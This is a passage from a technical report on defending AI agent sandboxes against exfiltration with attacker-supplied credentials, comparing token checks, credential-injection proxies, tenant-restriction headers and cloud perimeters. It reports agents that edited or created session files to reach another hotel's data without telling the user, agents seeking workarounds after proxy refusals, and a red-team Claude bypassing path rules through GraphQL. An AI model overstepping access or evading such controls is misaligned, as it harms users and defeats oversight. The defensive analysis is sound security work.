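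They used a hotel system run by the company where most of them work. Each hotel is a tenant, a customer whose data shares a database with other customers' data. The agent in the experiment was working for one hotel, but its user had permission to see three. A tool server held the database password, and the agent could ask it for reservations. Baig and colleagues compared three designs:

| Design | How the server chose the hotel |
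| --- | --- |
| Parameter | The agent named a hotel, and the server checked that the user had permission to see it |
| Session | The agent could not name a hotel; the server took it from the session |
| Parameter and instruction | As in the parameter design, but the prompt told the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data |

The 373 trials used eight model configurations. Some requests contained obvious injections. Others used a "plausible pretext", in which the user asked for the same figures from a second hotel to prepare a comparison.

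With the parameter, agents tried to read the second hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials with the pretext, and the server supplied it every time. The server's check worked correctly, since the user had permission. In the other 15 trials, three versions of GPT-5.6 did not try. With the instruction added, none of 33 trials leaked data, but Baig and colleagues point out that the true leak rate could still be as high as 10%.

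With the session design, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel. The agents still obtained another hotel's data in 12 of 56 trials by bypassing the tool. The experiment stored the session's hotel in an ordinary file, which some agents could edit from a command line. They changed the file in seven trials and created a new one in five, and none of them told the user. Eleven of these trials involved Gemini 3.1 Pro and one involved GPT-5.4 mini. Claude never did it.

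These twelve cases are the most useful result for a token-checking proxy. They show that some agents will change the value that determines their own access if they can write to it, even without being told to, so the proxy's copy of the session token needs the same protection as the hotel in that file.

Baig and colleagues say that their real system prevents this by naming the hotel in a digitally signed token. The system refused all the altered, expired and unsigned tokens they sent, but they didn't test whether it accepted a valid one. A signature alone wouldn't stop the Anthropic upload, because the attacker's API key is genuine. The proxy has to check both that the credential is valid and that it belongs to this session.

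Some agents in the experiment used the session file of a neighbouring trial. The server logged each request under the session named in the file, so some requests were attributed to the wrong agent, and one Claude trial at first appeared to have obeyed an injection because of what another agent had done. Baig and colleagues warn that most real audit logs have the same problem. An API provider would likewise log the upload under the attacker's account, with no record of the victim. A proxy set up to serve a known sandbox can record both the attacker's account and the victim.

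The experiment is limited evidence for the proxy because it used one system and tested reading with the user's own broad permissions, not uploading with someone else's key. Two of the models were also very small and had only four trials each. But the main result about the session design hardly depends on these numbers, because the tool doesn't give the agent a choice to misuse.

### The costs of interception

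Interception breaks some programs. Cato Networks' *Fixing TLS inspection Issues for Claude Code* explains that some developer tools, including Claude Code, don't rely only on the operating system's trust store. Some use certificate pinning, which means they accept only particular certificates or authorities for a given server. Others come with their own TLS software. These programs may reject the proxy's certificate even after the operator has installed the CA correctly.

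The failure is at least safe, because the program refuses to connect and no data leaves. It is also easier to manage in a sandbox than on an employee's laptop, because the operator chooses most of the software. But a coding agent installs new tools as it works, and it may waste time on a certificate error it can't fix.

Cowork avoids most of this trouble because its proxy decrypts so little traffic. Pluto Security notes that Python programs with their own list of certificate authorities can still download from PyPI, because the proxy leaves PyPI's certificate unchanged. But the proxy also can't see foreign credentials for PyPI, npm and GitHub.

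An operator could extend the check to more hosts, but would have to write a rule for each. The rule for npm would have to specify where npm accepts a token and which token, if any, belongs to the session. An agent that only installs public packages doesn't need an npm token, so the proxy could reject every request to npm that contains one. GitHub is harder because a request may name the receiving repository in its path, so a request with the correct token could still send data to the wrong repository.

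Decrypting more traffic also exposes more secrets to the proxy. Freestyle warns that an inspecting proxy has access to passwords, cookies and the full contents of requests. Anyone who breaks into the proxy can read them too. An attacker who steals the CA's private key, and can get between the sandbox and a website, can impersonate that site to any sandbox that trusts the CA. By default, microsandbox stores its CA in the user's home directory and reuses it for later sandboxes. Cowork makes a new CA at every start and never writes the key to disk, which is safer.

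The loss of privacy is small in Cowork because the proxy decrypts only requests to Anthropic, which Anthropic would read on arrival anyway. In Managed Agents, the proxy decrypts everything, so Anthropic can also see what a customer's agent sends to GitHub or the customer's own servers, including any credentials.

This defense still depends on someone writing the proxy correctly. Two flaws in Anthropic's other sandbox software support the company's warning about custom components better than the Cowork leak does.

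Sonatype's *CVE-2025-66479* describes a bug in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a tool for restricting what programs can do. Before version 0.0.16, the tool didn't properly enforce its network restrictions if the user had allowed no domains, so the strictest setting could leave network access open. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) reports that a flaw in Claude Code's allowlist proxy could let traffic reach hosts that weren't on the list. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

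A token check adds code that can go wrong. Anthropic reduced the risk by building Cowork's interception on the existing goproxy library, but the credential rules are still its own code. Even reading a credential can go wrong. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their parser accepted digits from other writing systems, such as Arabic, and converted them to ordinary numbers, so several names that looked different to an administrator would have given access to the same hotel. Comparing two complete strings avoids that mistake, which is a good reason to keep the check as simple as the one above.

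### Later versions of Cowork, and claude.ai

Anthropic has since moved most of Cowork off the user's computer, a change that Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) dates to July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, new sessions run in the cloud by default, and the local VM remains only for existing desktop installations. On the Pro and Max plans, the local VM remains only for tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026.

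In the cloud version, traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox. The sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass it, so an agent with root access there would no longer control the proxy. The sandbox holds only tokens for its own session, which expire within hours. This setup is well suited to a token check, but the overview doesn't say that the proxy rejects other keys. It says only that the proxy limits traffic to allowlisted destinations, and Cowork had the same limit when PromptArmor got a file out of it.

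Based on the overview, the sandbox may not always need access to api.anthropic.com. The part of an agent that calls the model is separate from the code that the agent writes. In local sessions, Anthropic moved the part that calls the model out of the VM so that Cowork would stay usable when the VM fails. After that change, the code in the VM may have had little need for Anthropic's API, and removing the host from the VM's allowlist would have been simpler than inspecting every request. In cloud sessions, both parts run in the same sandbox, so the host has to stay on the allowlist and the token check still matters.

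Anthropic has described this fix only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether claude.ai received it too. The latest dated update to Rehberger's post on Embrace The Red, from 30 October 2025, doesn't mention a fix, and in late May 2026 Oasis Security still listed the upload as being addressed. PromptArmor's May 2026 guide describes the network control for Claude's chat product as a domain allowlist, though a token check could exist alongside it.

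Anthropic's stated reason for putting the check inside Cowork's VM doesn't apply to claude.ai, which runs code in containers on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic can therefore identify which user's container sent a request, as it apparently does in Managed Agents. It is also merging chat and Cowork into a single product for Pro and Max subscribers, which may eventually give both the same sandbox. Anthropic hasn't said publicly that an attacker's API key would fail on claude.ai.

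## Proxies that supply the credential themselves

Cowork's sandbox holds a session token, and Anthropic's proxy checks that each request uses it. Other companies keep every working key out of the sandbox. In credential injection, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the real API key and adds it to each outgoing request. This protects the user's key from theft, but it stops an upload with an attacker's key only if the proxy also discards the key the agent sent.

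### From placeholder to real key

Software that calls an API often refuses to start without a key, so the operator gives the sandbox a placeholder string that the service itself wouldn't accept. Docker's agent sandboxes, for example, use "proxy-managed". A request then goes through these steps.

1. The program puts the placeholder in the header where the key belongs and sends the request.
2. The proxy reads the request. Either it intercepts the HTTPS traffic, or the operator has set the program to send unencrypted requests to the proxy's own address.
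3. The proxy identifies the sandbox and looks up the real key for its user.
4. The proxy writes the real key into the header and forwards the request to the service over HTTPS.

Step 3 matters when one proxy serves many customers. In the setup simedw describes at the AI company V7, each run has a short-lived token, which the agent's programs send to the proxy when they connect. The agent can read this token, but the proxy uses it only to determine which customer the run belongs to and what the run may do.

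A program signs each request to Amazon's cloud services with its secret key, and Amazon checks the signature. The key itself is never sent, so a proxy can't simply swap in the real one. LangChain, which runs the agent platform LangSmith, therefore has its proxy sign these requests again with the real credentials.

### Protecting one key and refusing another

Protecting the user's key from theft is a separate aim from stopping the agent from using someone else's key. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the first aim for Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents inside GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions. Programs in the same Actions job can normally read each other's secrets, so a hijacked agent could search configuration files and logs for keys, then post them in a public issue. To prevent this, GitHub moved the model provider's key into a separate container.

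Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* gives the same reason for using injection with the company's Hermes agent. An attacker who takes over the sandbox gets only placeholder tokens, which don't work without the proxy.

Uploading data to an attacker's Anthropic account doesn't require a stolen key, because the attacker supplies his own. Only the second aim matters for this leak, and achieving it depends on what the proxy does with a credential already in the request.

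AWF's *API Proxy Sidecar*, a guide to the firewall for GitHub's workflows, describes how the agent's container checks before each run that its environment contains no API keys and that the proxy responds. These checks test only the first aim, since both would pass even if the proxy forwarded an attacker's key unchanged. An operator could test the second aim by uploading a harmless file from the sandbox with a valid key from another account, then checking which account received it.

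### The same upload under four rules

Let c be the credential in a request, p the placeholder and k the user's real key. Request 2 in the earlier example uploads a loan estimate to api.anthropic.com with the attacker's key as c in the x-api-key header.

| What the proxy does with c | Key that it sends to Anthropic | Result of request 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes it through | c if there is one, otherwise k | The attacker gets the file |
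| Replaces a known placeholder | k if c = p, otherwise c | The attacker gets the file |
| Overwrites it | k | The file goes to the user's account |
| Rejects anything but the placeholder | k if c = p, otherwise the proxy sends nothing | The upload fails |

A proxy that replaces a placeholder still forwards the attacker's key in request 2, because it searches the request for the placeholder and doesn't find it. This flaw is easy to miss because the sandbox has no working key of its own and all its normal requests reach the right account.

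When the proxy overwrites the attacker's key, the upload succeeds, but Anthropic stores the file in the user's own account, so it doesn't appear in the attacker's list of files. The agent receives an ordinary success message, and the user may never learn of the attack unless the proxy records that it replaced an unfamiliar key.

Rejecting the key makes the attack visible. It also works better in innocent cases, such as when a developer asks an agent to test an app that uses a different Anthropic account. A proxy that rejects the app's key produces an error the developer can investigate, whereas one that overwrites the key sends the test data and the bill to the wrong account. However, the agent may react to the error by looking for another way to complete the upload, as agents in Davidovich and colleagues' experiment did when the proxy refused their requests.

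### What current systems do

In GitHub's agentic workflow firewall, AWF, a "sidecar" container handles calls to model providers. It removes the Authorization and x-api-key headers from each request and adds its own key. AWF's *Authentication Architecture* explains that this "prevents a compromised agent from injecting malicious credentials".

That protection covers only requests that reach the sidecar. Programs send their requests there because a setting replaces Anthropic's address with the sidecar's. The agent's other web traffic goes to Squid, a proxy that checks hostnames. Squid has to allow api.anthropic.com because the sidecar's own requests also pass through Squid. So a program that ignored the setting could apparently connect to Anthropic through Squid and send the attacker's key.

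GitHub claims that the agent can reach only the sidecar for API calls, but the guides describe no Squid rule that enforces this. GitHub's example of an attempted bypass uses a domain that isn't on the allowlist, so it doesn't show whether Squid would block a direct call to an allowed domain. This gap is inferred from the documented configuration, and an undocumented rule could close it.

The sandbox tool nono blocks this kind of detour. Its proxy refuses tunnels to any host for which the operator has configured a proxy route, because it couldn't read the requests inside the tunnel. The placeholder in nono is a token generated for the session. According to comments in the source code, the proxy validates this token before swapping in the real key, so it should reject an attacker's key.

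Cloudflare leaves the choice to developers, who write small programs called outbound Workers to handle requests from a sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives an example for github.com that sets one header, x-auth-token, and copies all the others. This replaces any x-auth-token value the agent supplied, but an attacker's token would still pass through in the Authorization header, where GitHub's API accepts tokens.

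Another of Cloudflare's examples forwards requests to approved hosts unchanged. A Worker can cancel any request, so a developer could add a check for foreign credentials. But Cloudflare's explanation is mostly about hiding secrets from the agent, and its examples don't include that check.

LangSmith's behaviour depends on the type of rule. For Amazon's and Google's cloud services, the proxy replaces whatever credential the request carries. For other services, LangChain says only that the proxy "injects" a header, not what happens if the agent has already sent one with the same name. An operator can also make a rule apply only to requests that contain a particular placeholder, which an attacker's key wouldn't match.

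Hosts without an injection rule are a larger problem, because LangSmith's proxy doesn't decrypt HTTPS traffic to them. By default, customers outside the Enterprise plan have a fixed allowlist that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, npm and GitHub. If an operator runs an agent on an OpenAI model and sets up injection only for OpenAI, the agent could still upload a file to Anthropic with an attacker's key. The operator apparently can't remove Anthropic from the list, because LangChain's policy replaces the customer's own access settings. Adding an injection rule for Anthropic might help, if the rule overwrites existing headers. The secrets tool fnox avoids the problem by refusing requests to any host without a rule.

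iron-proxy, the open-source proxy that Hermes uses, replaces placeholders. In one iron-proxy configuration example, the rule looks for a specific string in the Authorization header, so it would leave an attacker's key alone. Replacement rules also have an option called `require`. If this option rejects requests that lack the placeholder, it would stop the upload, but its effect in that case is unclear.

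V7's proxy is built on mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy. simedw's published sample code overwrites x-api-key on every request to api.anthropic.com, which is enough to defeat request 2, but it leaves the Authorization header unchanged. simedw writes that the production proxy rewrites "auth headers", in the plural, so it may replace both.

Airut, a system for giving Claude Code tasks by email or Slack, separates the two aims most clearly. Haulos describes a feature for each in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*. Credential masking gives the sandbox surrogate credentials so that nobody can steal the real ones. Foreign credential detection drops any credential that doesn't match the expected token, and Haulos gives Anthropic's Files API as the reason for it. It's unclear whether Airut drops the whole request or only the credential, but the attacker's account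 wouldn't receive the file either way.

Some companies that rent out sandboxes document what their proxy does when the sandbox has already set a header that the proxy supplies. Vercel's proxy overwrites the sandbox's header to prevent the sandbox from "substituting its own credentials", and E2B's does the same. Blaxel's proxy keeps the sandbox's headers and adds its own. If two x-api-key headers then reached Anthropic, the result would depend on which one the API read.

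| System | What it does with a foreign credential | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWF | Overwrites it in the sidecar | Whether Squid blocks direct connections to the model provider |
| nono | Rejects it, according to source comments | Whether the check covers every place for a credential |
| Cloudflare | Depends on the developer's code | Any default protection |
| LangChain's LangSmith, Amazon and Google rules | Overwrites it | The treatment of Amazon hosts that the proxy doesn't sign for |
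| LangChain's LangSmith, header rules | Adds the configured key | Whether that replaces an existing header |
| iron-proxy, replacement rules | Leaves it unchanged | Whether `require` rejects a request without the placeholder |
| V7, in simedw's sample code | Overwrites x-api-key | Whether the production proxy also handles Authorization |
| Airut, described by Haulos | Drops it | Whether the rest of the request goes through |
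| Vercel | Overwrites a header of the same name | The treatment of credentials elsewhere in the request |
| E2B | Overwrites a header of the same name | The treatment of credentials elsewhere in the request |
| Blaxel | Passes it through | Which credential the service uses if it receives two |

### Every place that can hold a credential

Like a token check, injection has to cover every place where the service reads a credential. For Anthropic's API, that includes both x-api-key and Authorization. If a proxy overwrote only x-api-key, an attacker's key could remain in Authorization, and the operator would have to know which header takes precedence to predict which account receives the file.

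AWF's sidecar avoids this by removing both headers before it adds its own. However, its published list of removed headers doesn't include x-goog-api-key, the header that Google's Gemini API uses. The sidecar probably overwrites that header when it adds the Gemini key, but operators need to check a list like this whenever they add a provider.

Some services don't take the credential in a header. According to Infisical's *Proxied services*, Telegram puts a bot's token in the path of the web address. A rule that overwrites headers wouldn't affect a token there, such as the one the InvisibleFerret malware used. Other services take the key in the query string, as fnox's documentation notes. Each fnox rule substitutes a secret in either a header or a query parameter, not both.

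The body of a request can also contain a credential. Blaxel's proxy can add fields to a JSON body, but it keeps the agent's value if the agent has already sent a field of the same name, and it doesn't change bodies larger than 1 MB. An attacker's key would therefore reach a service that reads its key from the body.

The safer procedure is to remove everything first:

```
on each request to a host with a stored key:
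    remove every credential, wherever the service accepts one
    add the real key in one place
    forward the request
```

The proxy has to remove the agent's key from the header even when it can't get the real key to replace it. If E2B's proxy fails to look up the secret, it still removes the sandbox's header, so the request reaches the service without that credential and will probably fail. In iron-proxy, an operator can set an injection rule to be skipped silently when the secret is unavailable. If the agent had sent its own key in that header, the key would presumably stay there, so the protection could disappear during an outage of the secret store.

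### Injection compared with a token check

Both methods require the operator to know every place where a service accepts a credential. A token check looks in those places for anything that isn't the session's token, while injection clears them and adds the proxy's own key. If the operator overlooks one place, both methods can let an attacker's key through.

For a token check, the proxy needs only a copy of a short-lived token, whereas for injection it needs the real key. Anyone who breaks into an injecting proxy may get the keys of every customer it serves. AWF's guide warns that the keys are also in a configuration file on the machine's disk, so the operator has to protect that file too.

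On the other hand, injection leaves no working key in the sandbox, whereas a session token that leaks through an undecrypted connection may work from another computer until it expires. Injection also works with any service that issues ordinary API keys. A token check is most practical when the service can issue a separate token for each session. Anthropic can do that for Cowork because it runs both the agent and the API, but a company that rents out sandboxes usually can't do it for other companies' APIs.

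Overwriting the credential also protects less on services where the path names the recipient, because the request gains the user's authority but keeps the path the agent wrote. On GitHub, the user's token normally can't write to an attacker's private repository, so the request fails. But any valid token can open an issue in a public repository, as Haulos found while testing Airut. If the agent tried to post data there with an attacker's token, the proxy would replace the token and the data would still be posted, under the user's name.

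A proxy can also combine the two methods by using the session token as the placeholder, as nono does. It rejects any request that carries another credential, and otherwise swaps the token for the real key. A proxy that already replaces placeholders mainly needs to refuse credentials it doesn't recognise instead of forwarding them.

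## Account restrictions enforced by the service

When an upload arrives, the service looks up which account the credential belongs to, but it doesn't know which accounts the sender's network should be using. The network can supply that information, and the service can then refuse every other account. If P is the set of accounts that the network permits, the rule is

> accept(request) = yes if account(credential) ∈ P, otherwise no

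The proxy no longer has to recognise or replace a foreign credential. It only has to attach P to the request.

### Employees with personal accounts

Companies faced this problem when they moved their email and files to shared cloud services. An employee who could open Office 365 with a work account at the office could also open it there with a private account and copy company files into it. Microsoft pointed out that network administrators used to block unwanted services by address, but all Office 365 customers share the same addresses, such as outlook.office.com. Blocking that address would also block the company's own email.

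Microsoft addressed this problem with tenant restrictions. A tenant is one organisation's separate space in Entra ID, the service that handles sign-in for Microsoft 365 and many other applications. Microsoft's example of the feature uses two fictional companies, Contoso and Fabrikam.

1. An employee on Contoso's network tries to open a mailbox in Fabrikam's tenant. The browser asks Entra ID for a security token, which Outlook requires.
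2. Contoso's proxy decrypts this request and adds two headers. `Restrict-Access-To-Tenants` lists the permitted tenants, and `Restrict-Access-Context` identifies Contoso as the company that set the restriction, so that refusals appear in Contoso's reports.
3. Entra ID doesn't find Fabrikam on the list and refuses to issue a token.
4. The employee sees a message that the IT department hasn't approved the other organisation. Without a token, the mailbox stays closed.

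The proxy has to decrypt only the traffic to three sign-in hosts, which is usually far lighter than the traffic to email and file storage. This is enough to restrict an employee, who has to sign in, but an attacker can sign in on his own computer and give the agent the resulting token. The agent then doesn't need to contact Entra ID, so the restriction never applies.

#### What version 2 changed

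Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* describes a version that keeps the policy in Microsoft's cloud. The header now contains only the company's tenant ID and the ID of its policy, so the maximum header length no longer limits the number of tenants. The policy can also distinguish between users, groups and applications.

More significantly, version 2 can check requests after sign-in, which Microsoft calls data plane protection. For example, SharePoint Online can refuse a token obtained elsewhere and brought onto the company's device. Version 2 can also block anonymous access to files shared by outsiders and to forms in Microsoft Forms.

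A company proxy that adds the version 2 header restricts only sign-in, so an agent in a Linux container behind one gets only that check. Data plane protection, which is still in preview, requires a managed Windows device to send the signal itself, and even then it doesn't cover Chrome, Firefox or programs built on .NET.

That check can still stop some foreign credentials. Software often signs in as a service principal, an identity with its own secret, and exchanges the secret for a token at Entra ID. Version 2 blocks the exchange if the secret belongs to an outside tenant. Microsoft logs the blocked attempt only in the tenant that received the request, which in an attack would be the attacker's, so the company would need its own proxy's records to notice it.

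Azure's file storage needs separate treatment because programs can write to it with a storage key or a signed link, without signing in to Entra ID.

### Google Workspace and GitHub

Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* describes a similar header, `X-GoogApps-Allowed-Domains`, which lists the company's domains. The proxy adds it to requests for \*.google.com, and Google refuses sign-ins from accounts outside those domains. Google warns that this doesn't necessarily stop anonymous access. The leaks through Google Forms apparently didn't depend on anyone's Google login, so the header probably wouldn't have prevented them.

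Google's instructions also leave out \*.googleapis.com, where programs write to Google Drive. Google Cloud has a separate header, `X-Goog-Allowed-Resources`, which lists the organisations whose resources a request may reach.

GitHub's version is better suited to agents. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025) explains that the proxy adds `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise` with the ID of the company's enterprise account, and GitHub accepts only members of that enterprise. The restriction applies to API requests as well as the website, so an attacker's token should fail at api.github.com when sent through the proxy, though it would still work from anywhere else. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) says the header also covers Git requests sent through the proxy and can list up to 20 enterprises.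 Git can also run over SSH, which has no HTTP headers, so the operator has to block that route.

The feature is available only to companies with Enterprise Managed Users, whose accounts the company creates and controls. These accounts can't post in repositories outside the enterprise, so a hijacked agent also can't open public issues under the user's own name.

For new customers of this kind, GitHub instead recommends its data residency service, which gives each enterprise its own subdomain of GHE.com. An ordinary allowlist can then allow that subdomain without allowing other enterprises' subdomains. HUMAN Security had suggested the same approach for Google Analytics. But a coding agent that also downloads public code from github.com still needs access to that host, and its requests there still need the header.

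### What model providers offer

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a header, `anthropic-allowed-org-ids`, in which a company's proxy lists the IDs of permitted organisations. Anthropic returns a 403 error if a request uses an account from any other organisation. The restriction applies to API keys and OAuth tokens as well as logins, and the hosts in Anthropic's sample rule include api.anthropic.com.

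This check is very close to the one missing from the Cowork leak. In the earlier loan estimate example, if a proxy had added the header listing only the victim's organisation, Anthropic would have refused request 2 because it carried the attacker's key. Request 1 would have succeeded with either the session token or the user's ordinary key, if that credential belonged to the permitted organisation.

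Anthropic doesn't mention the Files API in this guide, and its sample test sends only a chat message. Anthropic says in its guide to a similar header for Claude for Government that every request is checked, including direct API calls. An exemption for file uploads would be surprising, but a company that relies on the header should test this by uploading a harmless file with another organisation's key and checking for the 403 error.

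OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a narrower header, `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id`, which limits the workspaces a user can enter after logging in to ChatGPT. OpenAI tells administrators to apply it only to requests for chatgpt.com, and doesn't appear to document an equivalent for api.openai.com, where programs send API keys. Entradiff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists the hosts for each service's header. Claude's hosts include api.anthropic.com, while ChatGPT's are chatgpt.com and its subdomains. The rule for Google Workspace doesn't cover \*.googleapis.com, which hosts Google's Gemini API.

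| Service | Where the proxy adds the header | Effect on an attacker's ready-made key or token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 | Sign-in hosts | None, if the token already exists |
| Google Workspace | \*.google.com | No documented effect at \*.googleapis.com |
| GitHub, with managed users | github.com and its API | GitHub refuses it |
| Claude | claude.ai, api.anthropic.com and related hosts | Anthropic refuses it |
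| ChatGPT | chatgpt.com | No documented effect at api.openai.com |

Both companies also offer IP allowlists, which are easy to confuse with these headers. OpenAI customers can list up to 50 addresses or address ranges from which the API will accept their requests. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* (2026) describes a similar control for Enterprise plans. These lists make a stolen key less useful on another network, but they don't stop an agent from sending data with the attacker's own key, because the attacker decides which addresses his account accepts and can leave the control off.

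### Perimeters in Amazon's and Google's clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) can determine where a request came from without a header. A company can run its sandboxes in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS, and connect it to the S3 storage service through a VPC endpoint. AWS then applies the policy that the company attaches to the endpoint to every request passing through it, no matter whose keys the program used.

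The default policy allows everything. A company can replace it with one that has two conditions:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-examplecorp",
      "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-examplecorp"
    }
  }
}
```

`aws:PrincipalOrgID` identifies the caller's organisation, and `aws:ResourceOrgID` identifies the organisation that owns the resource, here a storage bucket. AWS allows the request only if both match.

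Suppose an attacker gives an agent his own AWS keys and tells it to copy the loan estimate to his bucket. A proxy with `*.amazonaws.com` on its allowlist would allow the request. With the endpoint, the attempt goes as follows.

1. The program signs the upload with the attacker's secret key and sends it to S3. The network routes it through the endpoint.
2. AWS checks the signature, finds it valid and identifies the attacker's account as the caller.
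3. The attacker has permission to write to his own bucket, so his account's rules allow the upload.
4. The endpoint's policy must allow it too. The caller's organisation isn't o-examplecorp, so the first condition fails and AWS refuses the upload.

The second condition would have failed too, because the bucket also belongs to the attacker. Each condition is still necessary because an attacker can vary the request.

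| Keys | Bucket | Caller condition | Resource condition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's | Company's | Met | Met | Allowed |
| Attacker's | Attacker's | Fails | Fails | Refused |
| Company's | Attacker's | Met | Fails | Refused |
| Attacker's | Company's | Fails | Met | Refused |

The third row matters most to a company that already checks or injects credentials. An attacker can configure a bucket to accept uploads from other accounts, and the agent can then write to it with the company's own keys. This request passes a credential check, but the resource condition blocks it by checking who owns the destination.

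AWS identifies the caller from the signature, wherever it appears in the request. For example, an attacker could prepare a signed upload link, which carries the signature in the query string. A proxy that checks only headers might miss the signature, but AWS would still identify the attacker as the caller.

The resource condition would block downloads that some of the coding tasks tested by Davidovich and colleagues needed, because those tasks used public files from other people's S3 storage. The company can add an exception that permits reading from the buckets it needs. It must also make sure the sandbox has no second route to S3 over the public internet, where the endpoint's policy wouldn't apply.

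Google's equivalent, VPC Service Controls, lets a company define a perimeter around its Google Cloud projects and networks. Google refuses requests that would move data across the perimeter, even when the caller's credentials are valid, unless the company has written an egress rule to allow them. An upload from a sandbox inside the perimeter to an attacker's bucket fails because the bucket belongs to a project outside it. To make this reliable, the sandbox's network should reach Google only through restricted.googleapis.com, an address for services that support the perimeter. Google doesn't offer Drive or the other Workspace APIs there, so this also blocks uploads to an attacker's Drive, which allowing \*.googleapis.com would permit.

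A company can also put some model traffic inside these perimeters. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI offer Claude, so an agent that calls the model through either one may not need api.anthropic.com on its allowlist.

### Anthropic's argument for checking inside the VM

Anthropic put Cowork's token check inside the virtual machine on the grounds that its servers can't identify where a request came from. But a proxy can add a label that identifies the source, and Anthropic's servers already refuse requests based on such a label. Cowork's proxy could have added the user's organisation ID to each request and left the comparison to the servers. Something on the sandbox's side has to take part in the check, because the servers can't identify the source of an unlabelled request, but the comparison doesn't have to happen there.

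Anthropic's choice to compare the API key with the session token was still reasonable for Cowork. Adding a header to an HTTPS request requires the same interception as reading the request, so Anthropic would have needed a proxy either way. Once the proxy could read requests, the comparison was a small extra step. It is also stricter than the header, which permits a whole organisation and so wouldn't stop an attacker who is a colleague of the victim and uses a key from the same organisation. Anthropic also documents the header only for Enterprise and Console customers, while Cowork was at first available only to individual Max subscribers.

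The service applies the restriction to the account whose credential it actually used for the request, so an attacker can't evade it by putting his API key somewhere the proxy doesn't check.

Service-side checks also suit companies that use many services. A company's proxy can add GitHub's header without holding a GitHub token for every sandbox or keeping a list of its developers' tokens. Proxy and service-side checks would work well together for a vendor that runs both the agent and the API, as Anthropic does. The proxy would reject the keys it could identify as coming from other accounts, and the API servers would reject the rest.

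### Keeping the header out of the agent's control

The headers are plain text, and none of the companies requires the proxy to sign them, so anyone can write one. Writing one is harmless in itself, because the header can only restrict access. Anthropic notes that a user still needs valid credentials for a permitted tenant.

An agent could send its own header listing the attacker's organisation, so the proxy must remove any such header before adding the company's. Anthropic warns in its guide for government agencies that a proxy that only appends its header will seem to work, because ordinary requests contain only one. If a client supplies a second, the request may fail or the restriction may stop working, depending on how the proxy combines the two. For example, a proxy that merged them into one list would permit both organisations.

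Anthropic suggests a way to test whether the proxy replaces a header the client has already set. The administrator sets the proxy's list to an organisation the company doesn't own, then sends a request that already contains a header with the company's real ID. A 403 means the proxy replaced the header, a 400 means both headers reached Anthropic, and a 200 means the client's header took effect.

A missing header is more serious than a malformed one. Anthropic rejects requests with malformed headers so that mistakes are visible, but it applies no restriction to requests without the header. If someone accidentally deletes the proxy rule that adds the header, the company's normal work continues and the attacker's key works again. The proxy must also be outside the sandbox and be its only way out, because requests sent by another route would not get the header. AWS's endpoint is stronger in that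 it has no header for the agent to forge, but it also depends on controlling the route.

An account restriction works only if the service has built the check. Otherwise, the server normally ignores the header it doesn't recognise, and the upload succeeds. Each package registry or monitoring service on a developer's allowlist would have to add its own check. Until it does, the operator has to check credentials in the proxy or remove the host from the allowlist.

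The company also has to control the network that the sandbox uses. In Rehberger's attack on claude.ai, the upload left from a container on Anthropic's servers and never crossed the user's network. A correctly configured `anthropic-allowed-org-ids` header would have restricted employees' browsers, but not that container. The same applies to cloud sessions of Cowork and Claude Code, where Anthropic would have to add the header itself.

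## Limits on operations, and leaks that remain inside the right account

Forcing an agent to use its user's own account doesn't stop every leak, because people can publish data from their own accounts. If a hijacked agent uses the user's token to post confidential data in a public GitHub issue, the request passes any check on the token, and the attacker can read the issue without logging in. To prevent this, the operator has to limit what the agent can do with a valid credential.

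### A public issue opened with a valid token

Haulos found this kind of leak in his own system, Airut, whose proxy already dropped foreign credentials and restricted the agent to certain paths on GitHub's API. He had Claude attack the sandbox every night as a test, and after several rounds Claude got past the path rules.

In GitHub's REST API, the URL path includes the repository's name, so Airut could limit the agent to repositories whose names began with `airutorg/airut` or `airutorg/sandbox-action`. In the GraphQL API, every request goes to the same path, and the body specifies the operation and the repository. Airut allowed all POST requests to that path, and Claude used one to open an issue in `airutorg/website`, a repository that the REST rules blocked.

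| | REST API | GraphQL API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method and path for opening the issue | POST, /repos/airutorg/website/issues | POST, /graphql |
| Where the request names the repository | Path | Body |
| Result under Airut's path rules | Refused | Allowed |

Claude wrongly attributed its success to the token having access to every repository in the organisation, but Haulos had issued the token for only two. The request worked because GitHub lets any authenticated user, including an app, open issues in any public repository, and `airutorg/website` is public. Narrowing the token's permissions would therefore not have blocked the request.

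The earlier formula for the recipient of a request needs another term to cover this case:

> recipient(request) = r(host, path, credential, body)

Haulos warns that personal access tokens, the easiest kind to start with, are even riskier. An agent with one may be able to create a new public repository and put the data there.

### Airut's two repairs

GitHub's command-line tool relies on GraphQL for routine jobs such as listing pull requests. Version 0.24.0 of Airut therefore reads the body of each GraphQL request and applies two rules, rather than blocking GraphQL altogether.

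When a request uses GitHub App credentials, Airut's proxy checks its node IDs, the identifiers that GraphQL uses for repositories, issues and other objects. The proxy rejects the request if it targets a repository outside the set allowed for the token. That set comes from the GitHub App installation that issued the token, or from a shorter list in Airut's settings.

The other rule is an allowlist of operations. GraphQL has three types of operation. Queries read data, mutations change it, and subscriptions deliver updates. If the operator leaves the `createIssue` mutation off the list, the agent can't open an issue anywhere.

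```
on each POST request to /graphql:
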